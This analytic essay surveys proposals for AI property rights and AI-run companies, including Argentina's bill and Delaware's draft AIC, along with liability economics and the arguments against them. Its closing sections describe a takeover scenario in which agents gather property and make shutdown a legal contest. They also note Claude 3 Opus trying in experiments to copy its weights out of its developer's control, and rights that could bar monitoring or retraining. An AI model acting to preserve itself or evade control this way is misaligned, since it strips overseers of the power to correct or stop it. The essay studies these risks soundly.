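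This assumes that an AI has interests that matter morally. For those who think morality is about satisfying preferences, having rich and lasting preferences may be enough. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, cared instead about pleasure and pain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Who Has Rights?* that if an AI is like a rock in its capacity for pleasure and pain, how we treat it does not matter morally.

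The moral claim also commits people to more. Its defenders accept that humans might peacefully lose most of their relative wealth and power, as landed aristocrats did in the Industrial Revolution, though many individual landowners still prospered. People who support AI property rights as a bargain can withdraw their support if the bargain goes badly, but this would be much harder to justify for those who think humans owe AIs property rights.

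Even an AI with interests may not need property. The preprint *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes five tiers of treatment according to how conscious, self-aware and capable of agency a system is. In the third tier, an AI would have protections like those in animal welfare law. In the fourth, it would still be property, but under strict oversight and liability rules. Only the fifth tier includes civil rights, except the rights to vote and reproduce. One reply is that protection without freedom suits children, who can't yet make good decisions, and that future AIs may make better decisions than adults.

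That reply works for an AI that wants to run its own life. But training might instead produce a conscious system that wanted nothing beyond its work, and a bank account would do it no good. The comparison with engineered servants suggests that making such a being would be wrong. If so, the remedy is to avoid making it, since giving it property afterwards wouldn't undo the wrong.

### Whether AIs with property would protect everyone's

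An older argument is about what would keep people safe, regardless of what AIs deserve. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who had to move to another country would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they could trade there without fear of theft or violence, and that they should judge future robots in the same way. At first, people would want robots that obey the law and make productive partners. Later, when robots were far more capable, people would be like retirees abroad, with savings but few skills to offer. Their safety would then depend on the robots using the same law with people as among themselves. Hanson also warns that newcomers might vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were very unhappy.

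Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why robots might keep such a law. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour. His example is Alaska, whose wealth outside federal property is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, and Alaska couldn't stop them. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. People would stop working and investing, as they did when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, because each would wonder whether its own would be taken next.

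In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi says that the right candidates for property are AIs whose desires persist across different contexts, and that giving property to a model like Claude 4.5 Opus wouldn't make sense.

A simple calculation, which Assadi doesn't make, shows how large a risk to their own property AIs would have to see for his argument to work. Let *h* be the share of all wealth that people own. If AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, an AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Let *p* be the added chance that the AI later loses everything because property has become less secure. The AI gains on average if (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) is more than 1, which is true when *p* is less than *h*. A 40 per cent risk therefore won't deter AIs if people own half of all wealth, but a 2 per cent risk will if people own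 1 per cent. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and any damage to the economy, both of which make seizure less attractive. It suggests that people would be safest from seizure when they owned a small share of wealth, provided that AIs saw at least some risk.

### Three ways the AIs could leave people out

Assadi considers three other arrangements that AIs might prefer. In one, a single AI owns everything. An AI that could defeat everybody else within days would have no partners to frighten, and his argument would fail. He borrows a model of this danger from Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips do more AI research. If *r* is above 1, improvements come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they fizzle out. Assadi thinks there is about an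 even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But past progress also used more chips and data, which would not be available in a sudden explosion, so he puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

He also expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. He cites models from around the start of 2026, which could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Gaps like that can close quickly, so they are weak evidence about how long AIs and people will need each other.

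Perhaps also only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination would keep their property. Assadi answers that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide information and can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their treaty, but one of them could secretly put a flaw in it. Unequal skill also doesn't usually lead to theft. A man selling ice cream on a beach keeps his property even though Amazon is far better organised than he is.

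In the last arrangement, AIs keep their property because they are AIs, and people lose theirs. Assadi doubts that the world would divide along this line when AIs and people could form mixed alliances. He thinks denying rights to AIs would make the division more likely, and cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. This arrangement is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because AIs would have a simple rule for predicting who will lose property next. If an AI believes that the seizures will stop at humans, *p* is close to zero, and even a small human share is worth taking.

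### When one group took another's property

The page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that AIs might enforce property law among themselves and still exclude humans, much as people exclude animals and, until fairly recently, excluded humans from other cultures. Assadi replies that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them, whereas AIs can talk to us.

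The Cherokees could talk to the United States and had treaties with it. Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged them to take up modern farming, which would let them live on less land and leave the rest to settlers. Many Cherokees did so, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the decision hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its offers, which made later wars worse. But his theory requires a different harm, that white Americans came to fear for their own farms, and there is little sign that they did. The government kept enforcing white owners' titles, including titles to land that tribes had lost.

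*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that such seizures can be profitable because the land may be worth more to the newcomers than the labour of the people who live on it.

Other conquerors, even the Mongols, didn't take everything, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. Assadi concedes that total expropriation probably benefited the colonisers of Tasmania. The islanders had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities with whom the Europeans could negotiate. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful and clearly separate society suddenly meets a weaker one, and that AIs that develop inside human institutions would be different.

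That difference matters, but sharing a legal system hasn't always protected people either. German Jews lived under the same property law as their neighbours, and the Nazi state took their property while most other Germans kept theirs. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology. As evidence that persecution spreads, he cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who began to object when the regime targeted Christians of Jewish ancestry, but although the persecution did spread, that didn't save its first victims.

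People would be safer if their property were hard to separate from the AIs' property. If both owned shares in the same companies and held the same bonds, seizing people's property would disrupt the AIs' own holdings. A register of owners could still be used to identify which holdings belonged to humans. Giving AIs property makes this mixing possible but doesn't ensure it.

### Whether ownership would reward alignment

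Assadi also argues that AI property would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If an AI owned its wages, the company that trained it could recover the training costs only if the AI wanted to repay them. Companies would therefore try to build AIs that willingly give money to their creators.

But an AI that wants to enrich its developer is not necessarily good for anyone else. A company could get its money back by training its AI to be loyal to the company. It could also avoid the problem by building systems without the lasting desires that would qualify them for rights. Giving companies a legal share of AI earnings, which the Windfall Trust article suggests as a way to keep them investing, would weaken their incentive to care what their AIs want, because a company with a guaranteed share gets paid whether or not its AI wants to pay. A small share would preserve some of that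 incentive but give the company less reason to build the AI.

### A claim to weights and computing power

The philosopher Sekatskaya goes further than any of these proposals. She argues that superhuman AIs will try to take over mainly because people can switch them off, and that people can't control them permanently. Her "Synthetic Social Contract" would make it a crime to delete an AI that qualifies as a digital agent. The AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and this ownership would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity.

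Ordinary property rights let people acquire and keep things, but don't entitle anyone to particular assets at the start. Under Sekatskaya's proposal, an AI would receive weights that a company paid to create and a claim on computers that may belong to somebody else. It could not lose them the way people lose property. A bankrupt printer may have to sell her press, but creditors could presumably never take the AI's computers. The computers would also need electricity and repairs, which a right to bodily integrity might not cover, since it doesn't normally include a right to free food. If the AI made a million copies of itself, each might claim its own computing power. Sekatskaya leaves open for public debate how to count digital agents and which systems qualify, and expects rights to grow gradually as each side shows it can be trusted.

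She gives several reasons why an AI would keep the contract once it was secure. It might have made human-friendly values part of its identity. Other AIs would help people stop any AI that tried to seize power. War would endanger the power stations and chip factories it depends on. The second reason, like Assadi's argument, holds only if there are many AIs of comparable strength, and the third holds only until AIs can run those industries themselves.

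Sekatskaya's contract would also remove some of the safeguards that other supporters of AI property want to keep. Salib and Goldstein rely on an AI having something to lose, and would not let it improve itself without human oversight. Under her contract, an AI could change its own weights, and its developer would need its consent to change them. A court could still fine the AI, but could not take the computers it runs on or order its deletion.

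## Proposals for companies run by AI agents

Supporters of AI-run companies want courts to have more power over agents than Sekatskaya's contract would allow. They propose that each agent act through a company, because the law already has ways to sue, fine and dissolve companies and seize their assets. The agent would make the company's decisions, but only the company would be a legal person, so nobody would have to settle whether the agent itself deserves rights.

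The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law might already allow this, even without a human owner. His argument uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners (called members) can write most of its rules. A founder sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The agreement stays in force, so the program directs a legal person that nobody owns. Statutes often dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some time, so Bayern also considered two LLCs that own each other. A 2023 article in *Science*, which Stan describes, made the more modest claim that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company. A judge might still refuse to recognise a company without owners, or treat the founder as the person in charge.

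### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a new general companies law. A few days later, Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced the "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), Milei thought it could matter as much as the limited liability company, which he traced to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. According to Daily Maverick's summary of the plan, the new companies could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, and Argentina would attract the companies with low taxes and a promise not to regulate AI. The government's model is Ireland. According to iProfesional's *Sociedades de inteligencia artificial*, it assumes agents will one day produce 90 per cent of global output, and it hopes to tax those that register in Argentina and work all over the world.

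MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes article 14 of the Argentine bill, which creates the "automated company". This is a company of any type covered by the law that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. It pays from its own assets for any harm its systems cause. The definition does not make the agent a shareholder. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the company registry in Buenos Aires, says in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the press has overstated the bill and that AI is still not a legal subject in Argentina. If he is right about the bill, an AI could run an Argentine company but not own one. Vítolo himself would make AI a legal subject in order to regulate it.

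The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which operate partly or wholly by rules written into blockchain software. Members could hold their stakes as cryptographic tokens. An agent with the key to such tokens might be able to use a member's powers in practice, but it would not have legal title to the tokens.

Sturzenegger told a Senate committee that automated companies would have the same liability as ordinary corporations and that there was no reason to think they would be less safe, according to La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. He said Congress could adapt the rules as problems appeared. Martín Soria, an opposition senator, asked what the international body that fights money laundering would think of such companies.

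Lawyers worry more about how to prove intent. Pessarini explains in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that the people behind a company could lose their own assets or face criminal charges if the harm was intentional. But Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviewed, asks how a court could find intent in an algorithm that has no will, and expects that it would be hard to blame a human even when the company has named one. The bill draws on academic work by the satellite entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman, who proposed oversight bodies, insurance, a human committee that shares liability, and an off switch. According to the AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman, the bill specifies none of these.

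In late September 2026 the bill was still in committee. A competing proposal in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, but with rules on human responsibility and on identifying a company's real owners.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware was the legal home of 68 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, in Fortune (2026) with John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* article and runs Norm AI, a firm that builds legal rules into AI systems. At the end of November, the draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027. It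 needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that exempts participants from particular rules. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. The table compares the draft with Argentina's automated company. An automated company can be of any type in the Argentine law, so the table assumes that the usual rules for its type apply wherever article 14 adds nothing.

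| | Argentina's automated company | Delaware's AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who may own it | Anyone who may own an ordinary company of that type | One member, which during the trial must be a Delaware entity such as a corporation or LLC |
| Who must fund it | Its owners, under the usual rules | The member, who must keep it adequately capitalised |
| What the agent may do | Run the ordinary business without staff | Manage any lawful business except banking, within a stated purpose |
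| What records it keeps | The usual company books | A signed record of every action by the agent, kept for at least two years after the trial |
| Who pays for harm | The company, and people behind it if they intended the harm | The company, and the member in cases such as fraud or underfunding |
| Who can close it | Its owners or a court, under the usual rules | The member, a court or the trial's administrator |

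Under the funding rule, an AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC that owed $400,000 would need assets of more than $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it.

Like the agent in Ana's company, the AIC's agent would have wide authority but no property of its own. The member would receive the profits and could change the agent's training and abilities. Under the draft, only the member could sue to enforce the company's rights, although Fortune describes an AIC that sues at its agent's direction. During the test, an AIC could deal only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, not individuals, so it apparently could not sell to consumers. It would have to tell each counterparty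 that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it.

Delaware's drafters also answer Serdán's question about intent. A court would presume that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen, and that the company knew whatever the agent could work out from its training. A victim would then have less need to prove what went on inside a model.

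Bayern's ownerless company would not be possible in its simplest form, because an AIC without a member must dissolve. One AIC can't be the member of another either. The draft doesn't clearly prevent an AIC and an ordinary LLC from owning each other, but the committee that admits applicants could refuse such an arrangement.

The member can close the company at any time. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can ask a court to do so, for example because the company has too little capital or has gone beyond its stated purpose. The administrator can order it dissolved immediately if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a crime or harm to the public. Each applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate its agent.

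### The exchange between Milei and Harari

Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. La Nación (2026) quotes him as saying that he had warned in January that governments might one day give AI models legal personality, and had never imagined it would happen four months later. He mainly objects to how many powers company status brings. According to The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), he argues that a non-human corporation could own assets, trade abroad, sue people and donate to political campaigns. In the Buenos Aires Times (2026) he calls this "a master key" to the financial, economic and political systems. If something went wrong, he argues, there would be no human to hold accountable, and the threat of prison, which restrains human executives, would not deter a machine.

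Harari also took up Milei's example of the Dutch East India Company. Milei had in mind Amsterdam, where the company's investors lived, but Harari wrote about Batavia, now Jakarta, where it ruled the local people for its own profit. He fears that a country could become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations might govern the inhabitants. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a translation of his article, includes his warning that people would find it even harder to rebel against such rulers.

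In a long reply to Harari, Milei argued mainly that legal recognition would make non-human companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. He said authorities could monitor them, disable them or withdraw their certification, as well as fine or dissolve them. He also pointed out that Harari's own book *Sapiens* had praised limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

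He also disputed the idea of corporate rule. In the English text from the Presidencia de la Nación, he argued that AI makes it easier to start a business, so companies should become smaller. He added that legal personality may be an "antidote" to concentration. He worried more about states, because only governments have a monopoly of power, while a company that must compete is always close to irrelevance. He accepted that the law might need adjustments over time.

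Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari and said that agents should have no more rights than a laptop. Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley uneasily sided with Milei on accountability, because if an unnamed agent empties someone's bank account, there is nobody to summon or fine.

That is a real problem, but registration solves it only for agents whose operators choose to register, and a fraudster has little reason to do so. The effect of the penalties on Milei's list also depends on whether the company has human shareholders. A fine costs those shareholders money, but if there are none, it deters the agent only if the agent wants to keep the money. Dissolving a company doesn't switch off its software, and an agent that holds the keys to the company's funds might go on spending.

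Harari's point about prison is strongest for the company without humans that Milei described, and weaker for Delaware's AIC, where a human or another company has to fund the business and can lose the protection of limited liability. Milei's answer on concentration doesn't consider that one person could own a great many small companies. This would also make the people those companies harm less likely to be compensated.

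### Objections to the Delaware plan

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, says in WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-governed companies could do. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the trial but sees little in the proposal to ensure it. The draft would let officials set the minimum capital and add conditions for admission, and nobody could appeal the committee's decision on an application.

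David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, reports that another law professor, Andrew Baker, considers the liability shield too generous. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that James Comer, the committee's Republican chair, has demanded documents from the governor because he fears that AICs could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Stan notes a possible conflict of interest because the official who would run the trial wrote the plan with the founder of a firm building the technology.

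Patibanda-Sanchez says Delaware is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be irresponsible for Delaware, as the leading state for company formation, to ignore AI-run companies.

After reports in 2026 of AI agents escaping from test environments, Delaware state senator Stephanie Hansen said the plan gave her pause. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, replied that those were technical sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware is proposing a legal sandbox with rules and a time limit. He compared the technical kind to a firewall and the legal kind to a fire code. The distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox relies on technical control, because the member has to be able to terminate the agent. Norm AI executives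 concede in a background paper that the behaviour of agents "may not be fully predictable".

Hoffman's objection is harder to answer. Ana, the print-shop owner, can already form an ordinary LLC and let an agent make its decisions. The AIC would give her more duties but also clearer protection from liability. As long as the company had enough capital when the harm occurred, she would not be liable merely because the company was her instrument or acted as her agent. That protection may appeal most to owners with the riskiest plans.

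The Daily Maverick repeats the investor Dave Blundin's argument for such companies. He says the world's largest asset manager has an AI adviser that is 99.9 per cent accurate but can't use it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million pieces of advice would include a thousand mistakes. A separate company with limited liability would not prevent those mistakes, but it could leave clients with more of the cost.

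### Thin companies and shared defects

In an analysis that Legal Theory Blog posted in November 2026, Claudio Zucca asks when limited liability for AI entities is compatible with efficient care, where those who can prevent harm take every precaution worth its cost. He finds that the low cost of AI entities and their shared models each make limited liability harder to reconcile with efficient care.

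Suppose an investor has $1 million and ten AI agents, each running a separate business. The investor can put all ten businesses into one company with the full $1 million, or form a separate company for each with $100,000. The table shows what happens if one agent causes $1 million of harm, or if a defect in the model makes all ten cause that much each. It leaves out insurance and any claims against the developer.

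| | One company with $1 million | Ten companies with $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One agent causes $1 million of harm | Victims collect $1 million and lose nothing | Victims collect $100,000 and lose $900,000 |
| A shared defect causes $10 million of harm through all ten | Victims collect $1 million and lose $9 million | Victims collect $1 million and lose $9 million |

In the first case, splitting the business saves the investor 900,000 dollars at the victims' expense. It also reduces the incentive to be careful. If a safety check costs 50,000 dollars and removes a 10 per cent chance that one agent will cause a million dollars of harm, it prevents 100,000 dollars of harm on average, so it is worth buying. A single company would buy it, because it stands to lose the full million. A company with only 100,000 dollars would save just 10,000 on average, so it would do better to skip the check.

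Zucca finds that capital requirements for each entity become ineffective when owners can split their activity this way. Owners who combine a few units of activity in each entity still avoid most of their liability. If an owner put two agents in each of five companies, a victim who suffered $1 million of harm could collect only $200,000.

Splitting makes no difference in the second case, because the harm is ten times the investor's money and the victims lose nine million dollars either way. The company that trained the model is best placed to prevent the defect, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of such harm.

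### Capital rules, insurance and developer liability

As a remedy, Zucca recommends treating all companies under common control as one for purposes of liability. In the first case, the victims could then also collect from the investor's other nine companies and recover the full million. This would not help with the shared defect, nor would it help with a single accident if ten unrelated people each owned one of the companies.

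Legislators could instead require every company to hold a million dollars. The ten companies would have ten million dollars between them, enough to pay for the shared defect. But Ana could not open an AI-run print shop with her 500 dollars, even though a print shop may never do a million dollars of harm.

Delaware's draft may protect victims better than its critics suggest. The member must make further contributions when needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce that duty. An AIC with 100,000 dollars that owes a million in damages is no longer adequately capitalised, so the draft, read literally, would make the member pay the missing 900,000 dollars. But the draft also states that the company's debts are not the member's, and after a dissolution it caps what claimants can recover from the member at the assets the member received. A court would have to reconcile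 these rules. Even a ruling in the victims' favour might bring them little, because the member can itself be an LLC with few assets. The draft requires proof that both the applicant and the new company have enough capital, but an applicant that is solvent when it enters the trial may be insolvent when the harm occurs.

Insurance could pay for harm that a small company can't cover. The Delaware draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but doesn't require it. Companies that use the same model are harder to insure because they can fail together. Suppose each of ten companies has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a million dollars of harm, so that claims average 100,000 dollars a year in total. If the accidents are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is only about 0.4 per cent, and the insurer can manage with modest reserves. If they all come from one defect, average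 claims are the same, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing ten million dollars at once. Insuring more companies that use the same model would increase that amount.

Capital rules for insurers may not cover this danger. One common standard requires enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of possible years. If a shared defect has a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing in a given year, the rule may require no capital against it, because 99.6 per cent of years pass without it. A developer who reduced the chance to 0.1 per cent would then get no reduction in required capital. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

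Zucca's main remedy is to make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and to have them hold capital to pay for it. He compares the present arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A developer also creates a risk and passes it on, but its victims, unlike investors, never agreed to take the risk and can't set a price for it. Regulators require lenders to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. If a developer had to cover 5 per cent of the nine million dollars that the ten companies can't pay, it would owe 450,000. Zucca calculates that it would have to bear nearly all of the nine million to take an efficient level of care. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full ten million, because no customer or regulator could then insist on that work.

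Making the developer liable gives it a reason to fix defects in its model, but the rule would be hard to apply. A court would have to separate defects in the model from bad instructions or bad later training by the company that used it. Delaware law would let the member change the agent's training, so the developer could often blame the member. A small developer, or one that gave its model away, might have no more money than the thinly capitalized companies. Requiring developers to hold capital in advance would protect victims but could leave the market to a few large firms.

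### Granting rights and duties piece by piece

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that legislators don't have to choose between full personhood and none. They too treat personhood as a bundle that societies grant to solve practical problems, and they think societies can grant its parts separately. If nobody can find the person responsible for an agent's contracts, the law could create an identifiable party for courts to sanction, without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Admiralty law similarly lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship itself, and a court can hold the ship in port until someone pays.

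The Delaware draft follows this approach by defining "person" to include an AI agent only where the word refers to the manager of an AIC. States that bar AI personhood have refused AI agents all the rights that come with it.

A legislature could meet part of Harari's objection by granting legal rights and duties separately, so that AI-run companies could own assets and face lawsuits but not fund political campaigns. Some of these rights and duties depend on each other, though. As the Law Commission pointed out, a duty to pay damages is of little use without funds, and a court can't punish an agent without knowing which of its many copies did the harm.

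Legislators may also be unable to grant AI-run companies some corporate rights while withholding others. In 2010, the United States Supreme Court struck down a central part of Congress's limits on corporate election spending, ruling that it violated the freedom of speech. An AI-run company could ask a court for the same protection, even if the law that created it deliberately excluded the right to political spending.

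## The case against letting AI agents own property

Opponents of AI ownership argue that because corporate rights are difficult to separate, legislatures shouldn't start granting them to AI. Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any right granted to AI, including the right to form companies without people, leads towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans. The name recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a strict utilitarian would have to give it everything. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

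Their paper divides rights into powers, such as voting and holding property, and protections, such as freedom from torture. Property is a power, so a legislature could protect AIs from mistreatment without letting them own anything. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, still expects a substantial push for full personhood from individuals, companies and AIs themselves. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, names three organisations that already support ideas like Milei's: the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights.

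### Who the owner would be

Hoel and Aguirre hold that a being can have the kind of personhood humans have only if it is conscious, is a single subject that lasts over time, and has good and bad experiences. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because such systems work as swarms.

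The swarm problem matters for ownership whether or not the AI is conscious. Suppose a thousand copies of one model trade from the same blockchain address, and one of them buys a server. The server might belong to that copy, to all thousand or to the model. If 999 copies then stop running, somebody has to decide whether the last one owns everything and owes all the debts. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) are much more open to AI personhood, but they see the same difficulty, because copies of a language model constantly appear, overlap and vanish on different servers. They think it would be easier to identify a robot that stored its memory and did all its thinking on its own hardware and couldn't be backed up.

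Registering a company avoids the problem, because the company owns the server however many copies of the model make the company's decisions. The dispute over property is therefore mostly about companies.

### Companies with nobody in them

Hoel and Aguirre say that Delaware's proposed AIC would in practice give its agent the rights of a corporation, although on paper the company would own everything. They trace the idea of an artificial person to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in 1250 that a monastery could hold rights as a *persona ficta*. Because a monastery had no soul, its rights were different in kind from a human's.

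They also refer to a "grounding" paradox in legal personhood for AI, and their premises do lead to such a difficulty. A human being's rights rest on consciousness. An ordinary company isn't conscious, but its rights can rest on the people behind it, since its decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out. A company with no people has neither basis for rights. Milei could answer that companies have rights because this is useful, and that a company can be useful without a mind. But then the company has to stay useful to people who neither own nor run it, and they would have to rely on regulators to keep it that way.

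Corporate status would also give AI agents rights beyond property. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes law professor Lynn LoPucki's list of what an algorithm could acquire by controlling a company, including privacy, a lawyer, free speech, equal protection of the laws, freedom from unreasonable searches and perhaps the right to spend money on political campaigns. The algorithm could then form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. If every such company set up two more each year, one company would become 59,049 in ten years. Delaware's draft blocks the simplest version of this by barring one AIC from owning another.

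The history of corporate rights gives the slippery-slope argument some support. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) treats corporate rights as the closest parallel to robot rights and argues that they have mainly given capital outsized influence over politics and law. It also predicts that robot rights would shield the companies that make AI from accountability.

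But courts have sometimes given artificial persons some rights and refused them others. In 1906 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a corporation is protected from unreasonable searches but can't withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. The decision doesn't show that such refusals will last once artificial persons have their own money and lawyers.

### From income to a contested shutdown

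QOSHE's *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), a reposted opinion article, warns that AIs could quietly accumulate property and contracts until they become an economic force that people can't control. In this scenario, an agent with property would buy computing power, labour and influence, courts would have to protect what it had bought, and people who later wanted to shut it down would first have to win a legal dispute. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

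An agent with a cryptographic key can already spend money on computing power and labour. Legal title would make this easier, because landlords and employees prefer to deal with a party they can sue. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes the worst case, in which a clever AI with full rights acquires resources, escapes control, copies or improves itself, and turns everything people love into paperclips. It is conjecture that an agent would save for years with this in mind. In experiments, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of its developer's control, which suggests a relevant motive but is not evidence of long-term saving.

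There is good evidence that companies run by people can turn money into political influence. The same would be true of AI agents only if they had political goals and the law let them spend money on those goals. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending.

Courts would almost certainly have to protect an agent's title, because legal title is a right that courts enforce. In the United States, the government must follow due process before it deprives a person of property, and must pay for property it takes for public use. Companies already have both protections.

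The last step is more complicated than opponents sometimes suggest, because if officials ordered a company to switch off its AI today, the company could already ask a judge to block the order. But a developer that sees its model behaving dangerously can stop it within minutes without anyone's permission, and nobody can sue on the model's behalf. Letting AI agents own property could take away this power, so it might change the developer's position more than the government's.

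How much would change depends on what the agent owned:

- If it owned only money, the developer could still switch off the model and leave the money where it was.
- If it owned the servers, the developer would need the help of a court or of whoever supplied the electricity.
- If it owned its weights, the developer could not lawfully delete or retrain it without its consent or a court order.

Human control over AI agents might weaken before anyone tried to shut one down. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), political rights for AI could make safe behaviour harder to ensure, for example by forbidding intrusive monitoring or deceptive tests. *The Full Rights Dilemma* likewise warns that a safety test might violate an AI's rights if it put the AI in an invented situation to see what it would do. Property rights alone would not create these restrictions, since an employer may test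 staff who own houses. The restrictions would come from rights to privacy and dignity, which is why opponents care so much about whether property rights would bring other rights with them.

### What the state bans cover

The bans on AI personhood in American states keep AIs from owning property indirectly, because only persons can own it. Idaho's statute denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excludes much the same things from its legal definition of a person. Utah's list includes land and real property, but only as things that can't become persons. None of these provisions mentions what an AI may own.

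Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit bans and call the situation unstable. Oklahoma's lower house easily passed House Bill 3546, but the upper house must also approve it. The Missouri bill is unusual because it explicitly mentions property.

Missouri's bill would ban AI managers, which would close a large gap left by a plain ban on AI personhood. Under a plain ban, a limited liability company can still be a legal person even if an AI makes all its decisions. A court in Utah would normally recognise a company from Delaware, and an AIC could argue for the same treatment because the AIC, not its agent, would be the person. Missouri's bill would stop an AI from managing a company formed in Missouri, but it might not apply to one formed elsewhere.

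The bans also don't stop an agent from controlling private keys. An agent in Boise can sign a blockchain transfer as easily as one in Delaware, but because of Idaho's ban, it can't ask a court there to return its tokens if someone takes them.

### Assigning the agent's acts to people

Opponents of personhood need another way to deal with agents that trade and cause harm. The usual alternative is attribution, which treats the agent's actions as those of a person or company. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts normally look for someone responsible, such as the maker of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. Some animal owners must pay even if they did nothing wrong.

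UNCITRAL's model law already takes this approach to contracts. *From Slaves to Synths?* concludes that AI doesn't need a new kind of personhood to take part in trade, and warns that personhood could make compensation harder to get. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing.

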